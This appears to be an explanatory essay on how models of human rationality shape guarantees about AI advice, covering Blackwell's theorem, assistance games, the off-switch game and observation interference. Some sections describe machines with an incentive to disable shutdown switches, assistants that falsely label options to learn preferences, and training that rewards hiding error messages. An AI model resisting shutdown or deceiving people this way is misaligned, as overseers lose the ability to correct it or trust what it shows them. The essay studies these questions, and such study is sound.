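# How Assumptions About Human Rationality Shape Guarantees for AI Explanations and Advice

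## What does a guarantee about AI advice assume about the person who gets it?

Many AI systems estimate a risk, propose a plan or explain a prediction, then leave the decision to a person, such as a doctor, manager or engineer. Computer scientists and economists have proved theorems about when such help leaves the person better off. Such a theorem is a guarantee, and the person it concerns is the receiver. To prove one, a researcher has to use a mathematical model of how the receiver thinks and acts, and these models differ greatly in what they assume she can do.

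*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses the example of a doctor who must decide whether to order an invasive biopsy. She has a chest radiograph, a risk score that a computer-vision model derives from it, and an explanation of the score, such as a map of the image regions that raised it. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if it finds disease and 0 if the patient is healthy, while not doing a biopsy has a fixed utility ε between 0 and 1. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy has an expected utility of p, so she should order one exactly when p exceeds ε.

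Suppose for now that ε is 0.5 and the doctor goes by the risk score alone. Half her patients get a score of 70% and half get 20%. The scores are calibrated, so 70% of the patients who score 70% have the disease. Without the score, she knows only that 45% of her patients are ill, so she orders no biopsies and averages 0.5. With it, she can order biopsies for the high scorers and average 0.6. But a doctor who thinks that any score above 10% calls for a biopsy will order one for everybody and average 0.45, which is worse than with no score. The score is equally accurate in both cases, so proving that it helps also requires a description of what the doctor does with it.

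Guarantees about advice have the form "if the receiver behaves as a stated model describes, her expected utility is at least X." X may be what she would get without the advice, or the best that she and the system could achieve together. This lower bound holds only for receivers who fit the model. Upper bounds are easier to establish because they can hold for any receiver. For example, Guo and colleagues define a rational benchmark as the average utility of an ideal reasoner with given information, and no one with the same information can achieve a higher average.

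### Beliefs and choices

"Rational" covers two separate abilities that are easy to run together. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, set them out as consecutive steps. First the receiver forms a belief. She starts from a prior probability of disease and, on seeing a signal v, moves to

P(disease | v) = P(v and disease) / P(v),

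which is Bayes' rule. Then she works out the expected utility of each action under that belief and takes the action with the highest. A doctor who does both, and orders a biopsy at 70% for a patient who turns out to be healthy, has made no mistake. Hullman and colleagues judge a decision by the information behind it and leave the outcome aside.

For the belief step, the doctor has to know how common the disease is and how often each score goes with it, and for the choice step she has to know what the outcomes are worth. Experimenters often don't give participants all of this information. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices. Only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, for a perfect reasoner to identify the right answer.

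If the adviser can choose what to show, the receiver also needs to know how it chooses. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that a person who knows an assistant's fixed policy and the rules of the situation can form calibrated beliefs even while the assistant withholds information. A calibrated prior over its possible policies is also enough. Suppose the doctor's software displays only scores above 50%. If she knows this, she can infer from a blank screen that the risk is 20%. If she thinks the blank screen is a technical fault, her estimate stays at 45%. With ε at 0.5 the error does no harm, but with ε at 0.4 she would order a biopsy for every patient whose screen is blank.

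Real people can also do one of the two steps well and the other poorly. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) reanalyses an experiment in which participants looked at charts, reported a probability and decided whether to hire a new player. They reported the probabilities poorly, but they had extracted much of the information in the charts, and their hiring decisions were nearly optimal given what they had extracted.

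### Two models of the receiver

A rational receiver carries out both steps perfectly. A Boltzmann-rational receiver, in the version that Emmons and colleagues use, carries out the belief step perfectly and the choice step with noise. She picks action a with probability

P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(b)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of a, the sum runs over every available action b, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always choosing the best action. With two actions only the gap Δ between their expected utilities matters, and she picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). For a gap of 1 that comes to 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

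A value of β is meaningful only relative to a unit of utility, because β and Δ enter the formula only as a product. For a high-risk patient the doctor's gap is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so at β = 1 she makes the right choice just 55% of the time. If a biopsy that finds disease earns 100 points instead of 1, and ε is rescaled to match, the gap becomes 20, and at the same β = 1 she errs about twice in a billion cases. For the same reason, statisticians who fit the model to data cannot estimate the scale separately from the utilities. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides, *Multinomial logit*, set the scale to 1 by convention. Values of β from different experiments are therefore hard to compare unless the experiments measure utility in the same unit.

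On the original scale, with ε back at 0.5, the same risk score has a very different value for different doctors:

| Doctor | Average utility without the risk score | Average utility with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 10 | 0.481 | 0.581 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 0.476 | 0.491 |
| Chooses at random, β = 0 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Orders a biopsy at any score above 10% | 0.500 | 0.450 |

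### Where the Boltzmann model comes from

The model began in psychology, with experiments in which people judged which of two lights or two sounds was stronger. In the simplest rule from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1959), the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its strength. If payoffs serve as the strengths, payoffs of 2 and 1 give chances of 67% and 33%. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out that this rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and that adding a constant to every payoff changes the chances. For example, adding 10 to both payoffs lowers the 67% to 52%. Applying an exponential function to the payoffs fixes both problems and gives the formula above, which economists call logit.

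The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula in 1974 from a different picture of the person. The scientific background to the economics Nobel Prize (2000), which McFadden shared, contrasts the two. For the psychologists, choice itself is random. McFadden's chooser always takes the option she likes best, but her utility contains a part that the analyst cannot observe. If that hidden part follows the bell-like Gumbel distribution, independently for each option, her choices follow the logit formula from the analyst's point of view, and the precision parameter is inversely proportional to the spread of the hidden part. Analysts cannot tell the two pictures apart from choice data of this kind, but the difference matters for advice. When a doctor takes the option with lower measured utility, she may have made a mistake on the psychologists' picture, and a system that talks her out of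 it helps her, whereas on McFadden's picture she had a reason that the system could not observe.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied the idea to game theory by modeling players who choose noisily and expect the others to do the same. In AI, researchers use the formula mainly to infer what people want from what they do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer another justification for it, which assumes that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough.

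Their derivation starts from a person whose reward falls short of the best available by ε on average (this ε is a shortfall and has nothing to do with the biopsy). If option c brings reward r(c) and she picks it with probability p(c), then

Σ p(c)·r(c) = max r − ε.

With three or more options, many distributions satisfy this equation. The derivation uses the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p(c)·log p(c), because it adds the least information beyond the equation. Attaching a multiplier β to the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives log p(c) = β·r(c) + constant, so p(c) is proportional to exp(β·r(c)). This multiplier is the rationality parameter, and each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. For rewards of 1 and 0, an average shortfall of 0.27 means β = 1, and a shortfall of 0.05 means β is about 3.

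This gives a modeller an assumption to use when she knows only a person's average shortfall. It isn't evidence that people choose this way. The link to satisficing is also weaker than it looks, because someone who accepts only options above a threshold never takes a terrible one, whereas the constraint here applies to the average and leaves every option some probability. β is also specific to one set of options, so using the same value for the next decision is a further assumption.

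The formula also limits what kinds of mistake a receiver can make. As Goeree and colleagues stress, serious errors are rarer than minor ones. With two options, the average loss from error is Δ/(1 + exp(βΔ)), which never exceeds about 0.28/β however large the stakes become. This bound makes it easier to prove reassuring theorems with the model.

The model leaves out systematic error. At any positive β, the better option is always more likely to be chosen, so no positive β reproduces the doctor in the last row of the table, who is wrong about every low-risk patient and would still be wrong if the stakes were ten times higher. Models that try to capture more kinds of error need more parameters. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) model the choices of AI systems in social dilemmas by combining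 noisy choice with short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the previous action and occasional lapses.

The formula also handles near-duplicates oddly, as the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960. A doctor who is indifferent between a biopsy and waiting chooses the biopsy half the time. Listing the biopsy twice under two names raises that to two thirds under the formula.

### Assistance games

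In the biopsy case everyone knows the doctor's goal, but much of the work on AI assistance doesn't assume this. In an assistance game a human and an AI assistant share one reward function, but only the human knows it at the start, and the assistant has to learn it from what she does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the original version and illustrated it with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

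Suppose θ = 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips to staples. If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she likes paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, and the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own output is worth 0.04 less, but the robot's is worth 3.2 more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, the best joint solution does not have the person act as an expert would alone.

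Such a solution is a pair of strategies, and it describes what the human and the robot can achieve if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns her own θ. This demands a lot of the human, who has to choose well and also know how the robot will interpret her choice. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the requirement that she be rational and gives a much faster way to solve the games. Emmons and colleagues relaxed the requirement that both parties see the whole situation. When they don't both see all of it, the assistant's actions can affect what the human sees.

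### Blackwell's theorem and garbling

The statistician David Blackwell gave the classic answer to whether seeing more can ever harm a rational person who decides alone. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he asked when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision, and in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he extended the answer to sources with infinitely many possible outcomes. The answer depends on the idea of a garbling, which is a signal that someone can produce from another signal without looking at the world again.

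QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has an example that can be recast as a medical test. The test shows red, amber or green for 60%, 30% and 10% of ill patients, and for 10%, 30% and 60% of healthy ones. Suppose a clerk replaces every amber result with red or green by tossing a coin. The new test shows red for 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones. It is a garbling of the old test because the clerk needed only the old result and a coin to produce it. No procedure can recover the old test from the new one.

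Blackwell's theorem states that a rational decision maker does at least as well with a signal as with any garbling of it, whatever her prior and utilities. The converse also holds: if every such decision maker does at least as well with one signal as with another, the second is a garbling of the first. If half the patients are ill and ε is 0.6, a rational doctor averages 0.690 with the three-colour test and 0.675 with the two-colour test. At ε = 0.5, she averages the same with either test.

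More information does a rational doctor no harm, because she can do anything with the original test that she could do with the garbled one, by tossing the coin herself and then following the same rule. Her best rule for the original test is therefore at least as good as her best rule for the garbled one. This argument relies on the full rational model, in which she reads each result correctly and without effort, and picks the best rule available to her. A Boltzmann-rational receiver does not reliably pick the best rule, and Emmons and colleagues show that she can do worse with the more informative signal.

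The theorem also implies that the explanation in the biopsy case cannot raise a rational doctor's average utility. Software computed the map of image regions from the radiograph and the risk score, so the map is a garbling of information she already has. As Guo and colleagues observe, anyone who expects the map to help is assuming that she falls short of the rational model.

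## When should a machine leave the decision to a person who makes mistakes?

A rational decision maker never loses by seeing a free signal before she acts. The decision maker can also be a machine, and the signal a person's yes or no. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to work out when a machine has a reason to let a person stop it.

A machine that pursues a fixed goal usually has the opposite incentive. It cannot achieve the goal once someone has switched it off, so it does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead studied a robot in an assistance game. Suppose it is considering one action, such as deleting a batch of old files, which is worth U to the person it assists. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three moves:

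- delete the files without asking, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- defer, which means proposing the deletion and waiting. She then either allows it, for U, or stops it, for 0.

If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. If it defers, it gets U only in the cases that she allows. The gain from deferring is therefore

G = E[P(allow | U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

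where P(allow | U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U.

A rational person allows the deletion when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring to her yields max(U, 0), which is never less than U or 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, so G cannot be negative. G is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to the deletion being useful and some to its being harmful, and zero if the robot is completely certain. Even a robot that is 99% sure of itself gains by asking, since a rational person overrules it only when it is wrong.

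The proof requires her decision to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the expected value of deferring would be some fraction of E[U], which cannot exceed the larger of E[U] and 0.

Suppose the deletion is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.2 on average. A rational person allows only the useful deletions, so deferring to her yields 0.6, a gain of 0.4. A Boltzmann-rational person makes the right choice with probability σ(β) = 1/(1 + e^(−β)), because her two options always differ by 1. Deferring to her yields 0.6·σ(β) − 0.4·(1 − σ(β)), which simplifies to σ(β) − 0.4. Subtracting the 0.2 from acting leaves

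G = σ(β) − 0.6.

The gain is 0.35 at β = 3 and 0.13 at β = 1. It reaches zero at β ≈ 0.41, where she is right 60% of the time, and below that the robot does better by acting without permission. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide by β instead of multiplying by it, so in their paper a β of 0 means perfect choice.)

### A race between uncertainty and error

The 0.6 in this formula is the robot's own accuracy, since a robot that acts without deferring is right 60% of the time. More generally, suppose the robot assigns probability q, at least one half, to the action being useful, and the person chooses correctly with probability p. With equal stakes on both sides, the gain from deferring is p − q, so the robot should defer when the person is more likely to be right than it is. A robot that is 95% sure should defer only to a person with a β above 2.9. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi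 Agent Games* (2025) sets up the off-switch game with the same two uncertainties, about which option the person prefers and whether she will act rationally.

Once the person can make mistakes, then, the guarantee turns into a race between the robot's uncertainty and her error rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v:

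G = v × E[slope] − |μ| × P(overrule).

The slope is the rate at which P(allow | U) rises with U, and an overrule is any decision that differs from what the robot would have done alone. The formula follows from an identity for normal variables, E[U·f(U)] = μ·E[f(U)] + v·E[f′(U)], with f(U) = P(allow | U). The formula's first term is the benefit of the person responding to U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The last term is the expected loss if she overruled the robot equally often but at random.

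For example, suppose the robot expects the deletion to be worth 1, and the person judges its worth with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. (Her choices are then almost the same as those of a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1.7.) Deferring to her loses 0.13 if the robot's own uncertainty about the worth has a standard deviation of 0.5, but gains 0.32 if that standard deviation is 2.

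Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler cannot judge whether the car is doing it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) considers a robot that receives orders over time and proves that the best such robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational. A robot that always obeys is limited by the person's ability to decide, but one that infers her preferences from her orders can do better than it would by following them.

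A designer could encourage a robot to defer by making it very uncertain about what the person wants, but this would also make it less useful to her. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the reduction was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

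Too little uncertainty is more dangerous. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that an action is useful, when the true chance is only 60%, and the person is right 80% of the time. The robot calculates that deferring loses 0.15, so it acts, but deferring would actually gain 0.2. If the person were rational, the same robot would still defer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which errors in the robot's model of the reward, such as a programmer might make, remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey argues for systems that obey these commands under weaker assumptions, such as the assumption that one small, verified module works correctly.

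*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn the person's actual preferences. The proof for the rational person rules out both by assuming that the machine maximises expected utility and that her answer always reveals whether U is positive.

### Errors that do not shrink as the stakes grow

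The Boltzmann model strongly affects these conclusions when the stakes are high, because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. A person with β = 0.3 makes the right choice 57% of the time when the deletion is worth +1 or −1, and 95% of the time when it is worth +10 or −10. If the robot is still 60% sure, deferring to her loses 0.03 in the first case and gains 3.5 in the second, compared with acting on its own. For any β above zero, deferring is worthwhile if the stakes are high enough. The model therefore implies that the car should give the toddler an off switch when the danger is great enough.

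*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) uses a different model of error, in which a p-rational person picks the better of two options with probability p. If p is fixed at 57%, deferring to her in the example loses 0.03 at the low stakes and ten times as much at the high stakes, and raising the stakes never turns the loss into a gain.

Wängberg and colleagues also let p depend on whether the action is useful or harmful. The robot should then prefer deferring to acting when the harm that the person prevents exceeds the benefit that she blocks:

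P(harmful) × P(she stops it | harmful) × average harm > P(useful) × P(she stops it | useful) × average benefit.

In the deletion example, a cautious person who stops 95% of harmful deletions and 30% of useful ones prevents 0.38 of harm and blocks 0.18 of benefit, so the robot gains 0.20 by asking her. Someone who stops only 10% of harmful deletions and no useful ones also passes the test, with a gain of 0.04. So a robot can have an incentive to defer to a person who provides very little protection.

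According to Wängberg and colleagues, five numbers are enough to determine the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of error: the probability that the action is useful, the average benefit, the average harm, and how reliable the person is when the action is useful and when it is harmful. This holds only if the person's errors are unrelated to the size of the benefit or harm. Suppose half of all harmful actions do 1 unit of harm and half do 9. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 allows 27% of the minor ones and almost none of the serious ones, or 13% overall. Multiplying 13% by the average harm of 5 gives an expected loss of 0.67 per harmful action, five times the true figure of 0.13. The robot can therefore rely on the five numbers if the person is p-rational, but it needs the full calculation if the person is Boltzmann-rational.

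Game theory normally deals with rational players, so Wängberg and colleagues replace the person with a rational stand-in who makes the same choices. With two options, a mistake always means picking the worse one. A p-rational person therefore behaves like a stand-in who, with probability p, wants to maximise the person's utility and otherwise wants to minimise it. The robot's payoff still depends on the person's original utility. If it depended on the stand-in's goals instead, no choice would count as a mistake, and the robot would always have reason to defer.

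### Learning from a person who cannot always choose

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a person who minimises her own utility is counterintuitive, and point out that the robot in that model never learns her preferences. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message to another, who then acts. Here the person sends comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers, and the robot uses them to estimate a probability distribution over her possible utility functions. It then implements a new option, keeps the status quo or defers to her. If it defers, she chooses with normally distributed noise added to the utility of each option.

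The original theorem still holds in this setting. Deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and if her choices are noisy, the robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about her utility. Even then, she may be too unreliable to defer to. Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 cases with 30 noisy comparisons each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while robots that kept an approximate distribution sometimes did. This illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, since a single estimate leaves no uncertainty by construction.

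The signalling game also covers cases where asking the person lowers her utility. In these cases, a robot that is certain of her utility never defers, even if she is rational, and an uncertain robot defers only if the gain from deferring exceeds the loss from asking. In the deletion example, consulting a rational person is not worthwhile if the interruption lowers her utility by more than 0.4.

A person may also be unable to rank her options. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) first consider someone who cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are close, and they reach the same conclusions as for noisy choice. They then consider someone with several goals and no fixed way of trading them off. An employee who handles refunds may care about both cash flow and the company's returns policy.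 Suppose a proposal is better than the status quo by 3 on cash and worse by 2 on policy. If she has to choose, she weighs the two goals against each other, with weights that vary a little each time. If her weight on cash averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she accepts the proposal 84% of the time.

She is fully rational by the standards of the model, but a robot that represents her preferences with a single utility function will interpret these reversals as errors. If it is also certain of that function, it will never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues argue that the usual way of collecting preferences for training language models has this flaw, because raters must pick one of two answers and cannot say that they are incomparable.

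Allowing that reply solves part of the problem, because no other move is then better than deferring to a rational person. This result is weaker than the original theorem, because when the options are incomparable for her, the robot cannot rank its own moves either and remains undecided.

The same paper proposes giving shutdown commands absolute priority, so that no gain on a task could outweigh one. The robot would then have no reason to weigh a command against its own estimate of U. But the extension to a person who makes mistakes assumes that her errors affect only her choices about the task and never the shutdown command. This is the most doubtful assumption in the case of the toddler in the car.

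### When each side knows something different

So far the person has always known U, even if she has acted on it unreliably. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and keep her perfectly rational. In their main example she wants an assistant to delete some files by running a piece of code. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

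| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she stops it, and +2 on version 2.0, so she allows it. The overall average is 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which she allows on version 2.0 and stops on version 1.0. This raises the average to 1.75. Always asking does worse here, even though she makes no mistakes, because she lacks a fact that the assistant has.

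Garber and colleagues prove that if one side's information is a garbling of the other's, the better-informed side can make every decision at no loss. In the original off-switch game, the person was the better-informed side, so the robot could always defer to her.

The best plan can have an assistant defer less when the person knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system and two types of code, the person at first sees only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is then for the assistant always to ask, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, always asking gives 7/6, but the pair can get 4/3 if the assistant runs one type of code without asking. Her extra information lets them run the code in every case except the one with a payoff of −5, but only if the assistant sometimes acts alone.

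More communication can also make an assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant always defers until it is given one extra message to send, and then almost never does. But if it can send everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss.

In all these examples, the plan that gives the person the highest payoff includes the machine acting alone. Garber and colleagues point out that this is good for her only if the payoff function captures everything she cares about. They leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

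Under an optimal plan, the person can learn something from the fact that the assistant asks her. In the first example, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern. Finding the best joint plan is computationally hard in general, so Garber and colleagues also consider a person who ignores this clue and relies only on her own observation. The assistant still sometimes does better by acting without her, and giving her more information can still make it defer less. But extra information can now leave her worse off, whereas it never lowers the average payoff when both sides follow the best joint plan.

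## Would an assistant that shares your goals ever show you less?

In the games of Garber and colleagues, an assistant influences the outcome by choosing whether to ask. Many AI assistants also choose what a person sees, because they search, filter and summarise for her. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant would ever withhold information from a person whose goals it fully shares. In their assistance game, each side may see only part of the situation. They find three reasons to withhold: the assistant may have information it can convey only by withholding something else, it may need to find out what the person wants, or she may make mistakes when choosing.

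An assistant's action is observation-interfering if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the person a strictly more informative signal. "More informative" is used in Blackwell's sense, meaning that the signal she gets is a garbling of the one she could have had, but not the reverse. An assistant that skips a slow test to save her time does not interfere, because running the test would have taken up that time.

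Suppose an assistant installs a software library on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. A user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the library is there and −2 if it isn't. The machine keeps no log by default, but the assistant can turn logging on without any penalty. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and averages 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though she will then see when its installations fail.

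An assistant trained on human ratings can have the opposite incentive, because ratings depend on what the rater sees. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training rewards hiding error messages. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis that covers the same three reasons for interference, also describes how this training can lead to deception when raters see only part of what happened. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what happens, whether or not the human sees it, so the assistant gains nothing by hiding a failed installation.

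The logging example illustrates a general theorem. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, meaning the person can work out everything it has observed from her own observations, then some optimal pair of strategies involves no interfering actions, and the person can take whatever she sees at face value. The proof extends the coin-tossing argument behind Blackwell's theorem. It starts with an optimal pair in which the assistant does interfere, and replaces each interfering action with its more informative alternative. The person can then garble the better signal herself and act exactly as before, so the new pair performs just as well. She can do this only because the assistant has no private information, which lets her work out when it would have interfered.

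### Filtering a list

Now suppose the person asks for a list of the available versions of a software library. The library has ten versions, of which six are available, and two of those six are compatible with her other software. The assistant can see which ones are compatible and she can't, but all it can do is remove versions from the list. Installing a compatible version is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. With the full list, she succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, she always succeeds.

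In this game, every optimal pair of strategies includes interfering actions. The person benefits even if she doesn't know that the assistant has filtered the list, because she can install any version on it.

Filtering the list counts as interference, even though the filtered list is more useful to her, because the definition looks at one action at a time. Someone who doesn't know why a version is missing learns less from a shorter list. But if she knows the assistant's rule, the filtered list also tells her which versions are compatible, which the full list does not. Neither list is then a garbling of the other.

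Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition for the assistant's whole policy, its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. This definition assumes the person knows which policy the assistant follows. A policy interferes if another policy would give her a strictly more informative signal with the same effects on the world and the same immediate rewards. The filter interferes under the action-level definition but not under this one.

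With this definition, every assistance game again has an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy does not interfere. To prove this, Emmons and colleagues choose, among the optimal policies at each step, the one that leaves the person least uncertain about the world, as measured by entropy. A more informative policy would also be optimal, because she could garble the extra information herself, and it would leave her even less uncertain, so they would have chosen it instead.

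The two definitions can also give different answers when an assistant replaces a reading. Suppose a faulty thermometer shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. An assistant with better evidence could overwrite the number with its own estimate. Each overwrite is an interfering action, but someone who knows the policy learns more from the estimate than from the original number. Doing nothing can count as interference too. If an assistant knows a door is locked, it could show the person by visibly trying the handle, so leaving the handle alone withholds that information.

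These results depend heavily on whether the person knows the assistant's policy. If she does, her beliefs stay calibrated, as the doctor's did with the blank screen, which is why Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". If the policy changes over time, she also has to know how it changes. Someone who doesn't know about the filter will still install a working version, but she may conclude that the missing versions are unavailable. If she then tells this to a colleague whose software needs one of them, the filter has caused harm that isn't included in the example's payoffs.

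The assistant could avoid all this by telling her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if it can send her everything it has observed, some optimal pair involves no interfering actions. They doubt that this is enough in practice, because people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other, and because reading messages takes time and effort. Someone who asks for a summary of forty web pages, for instance, wants the assistant to leave out most of their content.

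### Disguising a choice to learn what she wants

The person may also know something the assistant needs. In the paperclip example, she gave up a little of her own output to show the robot what she wanted. Emmons and colleagues consider someone who acts naively. When her choice does not affect the state of the world, she takes whatever gives her the most immediate reward and does not give up any of it to send a message.

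Suppose she must choose one of two machines on a computing cluster. Some machines are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPU machines come in two brands. She gets 1 for a machine of the kind she favours and 0 otherwise. Later, the assistant chooses between a GPU and a CPU machine for her, and the right choice is worth 10. It doesn't know her preferences, and every combination of them is equally likely.

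If both machines on offer are CPU machines, her choice shows only which brand she prefers. She gets 1 now, and the assistant's later guess is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the assistant falsely labels one of the two as a GPU machine, her choice shows whether she wants GPUs or CPUs. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the assistant's later choice is always right, so the total is 10.5. Even if she knows the assistant sometimes does this, following the labels is still her best naive choice, because some of them are genuine.

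Emmons and colleagues use this example to prove that in some games, every optimal pair has either a person who does not act naively or an assistant that interferes at the level of both actions and policies. This holds even if the assistant has no private information or can send the person unlimited messages, because the result depends on what she tells the assistant.

An honest assistant could get the same 10.5 if the two of them had agreed on a code. When both machines are CPU machines, she could pick the first to signal that she prefers GPUs and the second to signal that she prefers CPUs. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because she would have to ignore her preference between the machines in front of her.

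The human and the assistant might learn a code over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives an algorithm for each and compares their total reward with a benchmark of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would earn. Over T rounds, the shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4) if the human and assistant start with no agreement, and as √T if they first agree on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. For 10,000 rounds, these are 1,000 and 100, before constant and logarithmic factors. However, the human has to follow her algorithm too, which is demanding for someone who only wants to run a job.

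The obvious alternative is to ask her. Emmons and colleagues prove that if messages can pass freely in both directions, some optimal pair has a naive person and an assistant that never interferes. But they argue that an assistant with many decisions to make would become tiresome if it asked about each one. In the cluster example, asking and labelling the machines honestly yields 11 minus the burden of the question, so the false label is better only if that burden exceeds 0.5, or a twentieth of what the later choice is worth.

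### Less detail for a person who makes mistakes

The third reason for interference requires no private information on either side. A person has to run a command with one of two flags (settings that change what the command does). One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with all four possibilities equally likely. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which reveals which flag is better and by how much, or a short summary, which reveals only the better flag. The summary is a garbling of the manual page, so showing it is an interfering action.

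A rational person picks the better flag in both cases and averages 4. A Boltzmann-rational person picks it with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap in expected utility and σ is the same function as in the deletion example. With the summary, the gap is always 4, and with the manual page it is 1 half the time and 7 half the time. Her average utility is therefore

summary: 4·σ(4β)

manual page: ½·[σ(β) + 7·σ(7β)].

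At β = 1, the summary yields 3.93 and the manual page 3.86, so an assistant that cares only about her utility will show her the summary.

With the summary, she picks the wrong flag 1.8% of the time. With the manual page, she is wrong 27% of the time when the gap is 1 and 0.1% when it is 7. Learning that little is at stake makes her careless, and she loses more from this than she gains from extra care when the stakes are high.

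In Emmons and colleagues' calculation, the person understands both texts perfectly and makes errors only when she chooses. The calculation therefore leaves out the risk they mention when introducing the example, that the manual page is more complicated and so easier to misinterpret. A one-line manual page with the same content would do her the same harm. Someone who gets lost in long documents may well be better off with a summary, but this model does not explain why.

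For every β, there is a game in which withholding detail is optimal, because rescaling the utilities has the same effect on her choices as changing β. Emmons and colleagues also show that if the utilities stay at 1 and 7, the better choice depends on β. The figures below and the explanation that follows extend their calculation:

| β | Average utility with the summary | Average utility with the manual page |
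|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3.26 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 1.3 | 3.98 | 3.89 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

The manual page and the summary are equally good at a β of about 0.77. Below that, the manual page is better by as much as 0.34, and above it the summary is better by at most 0.09. So an assistant that doesn't know how reliable the person is risks more by showing the summary.

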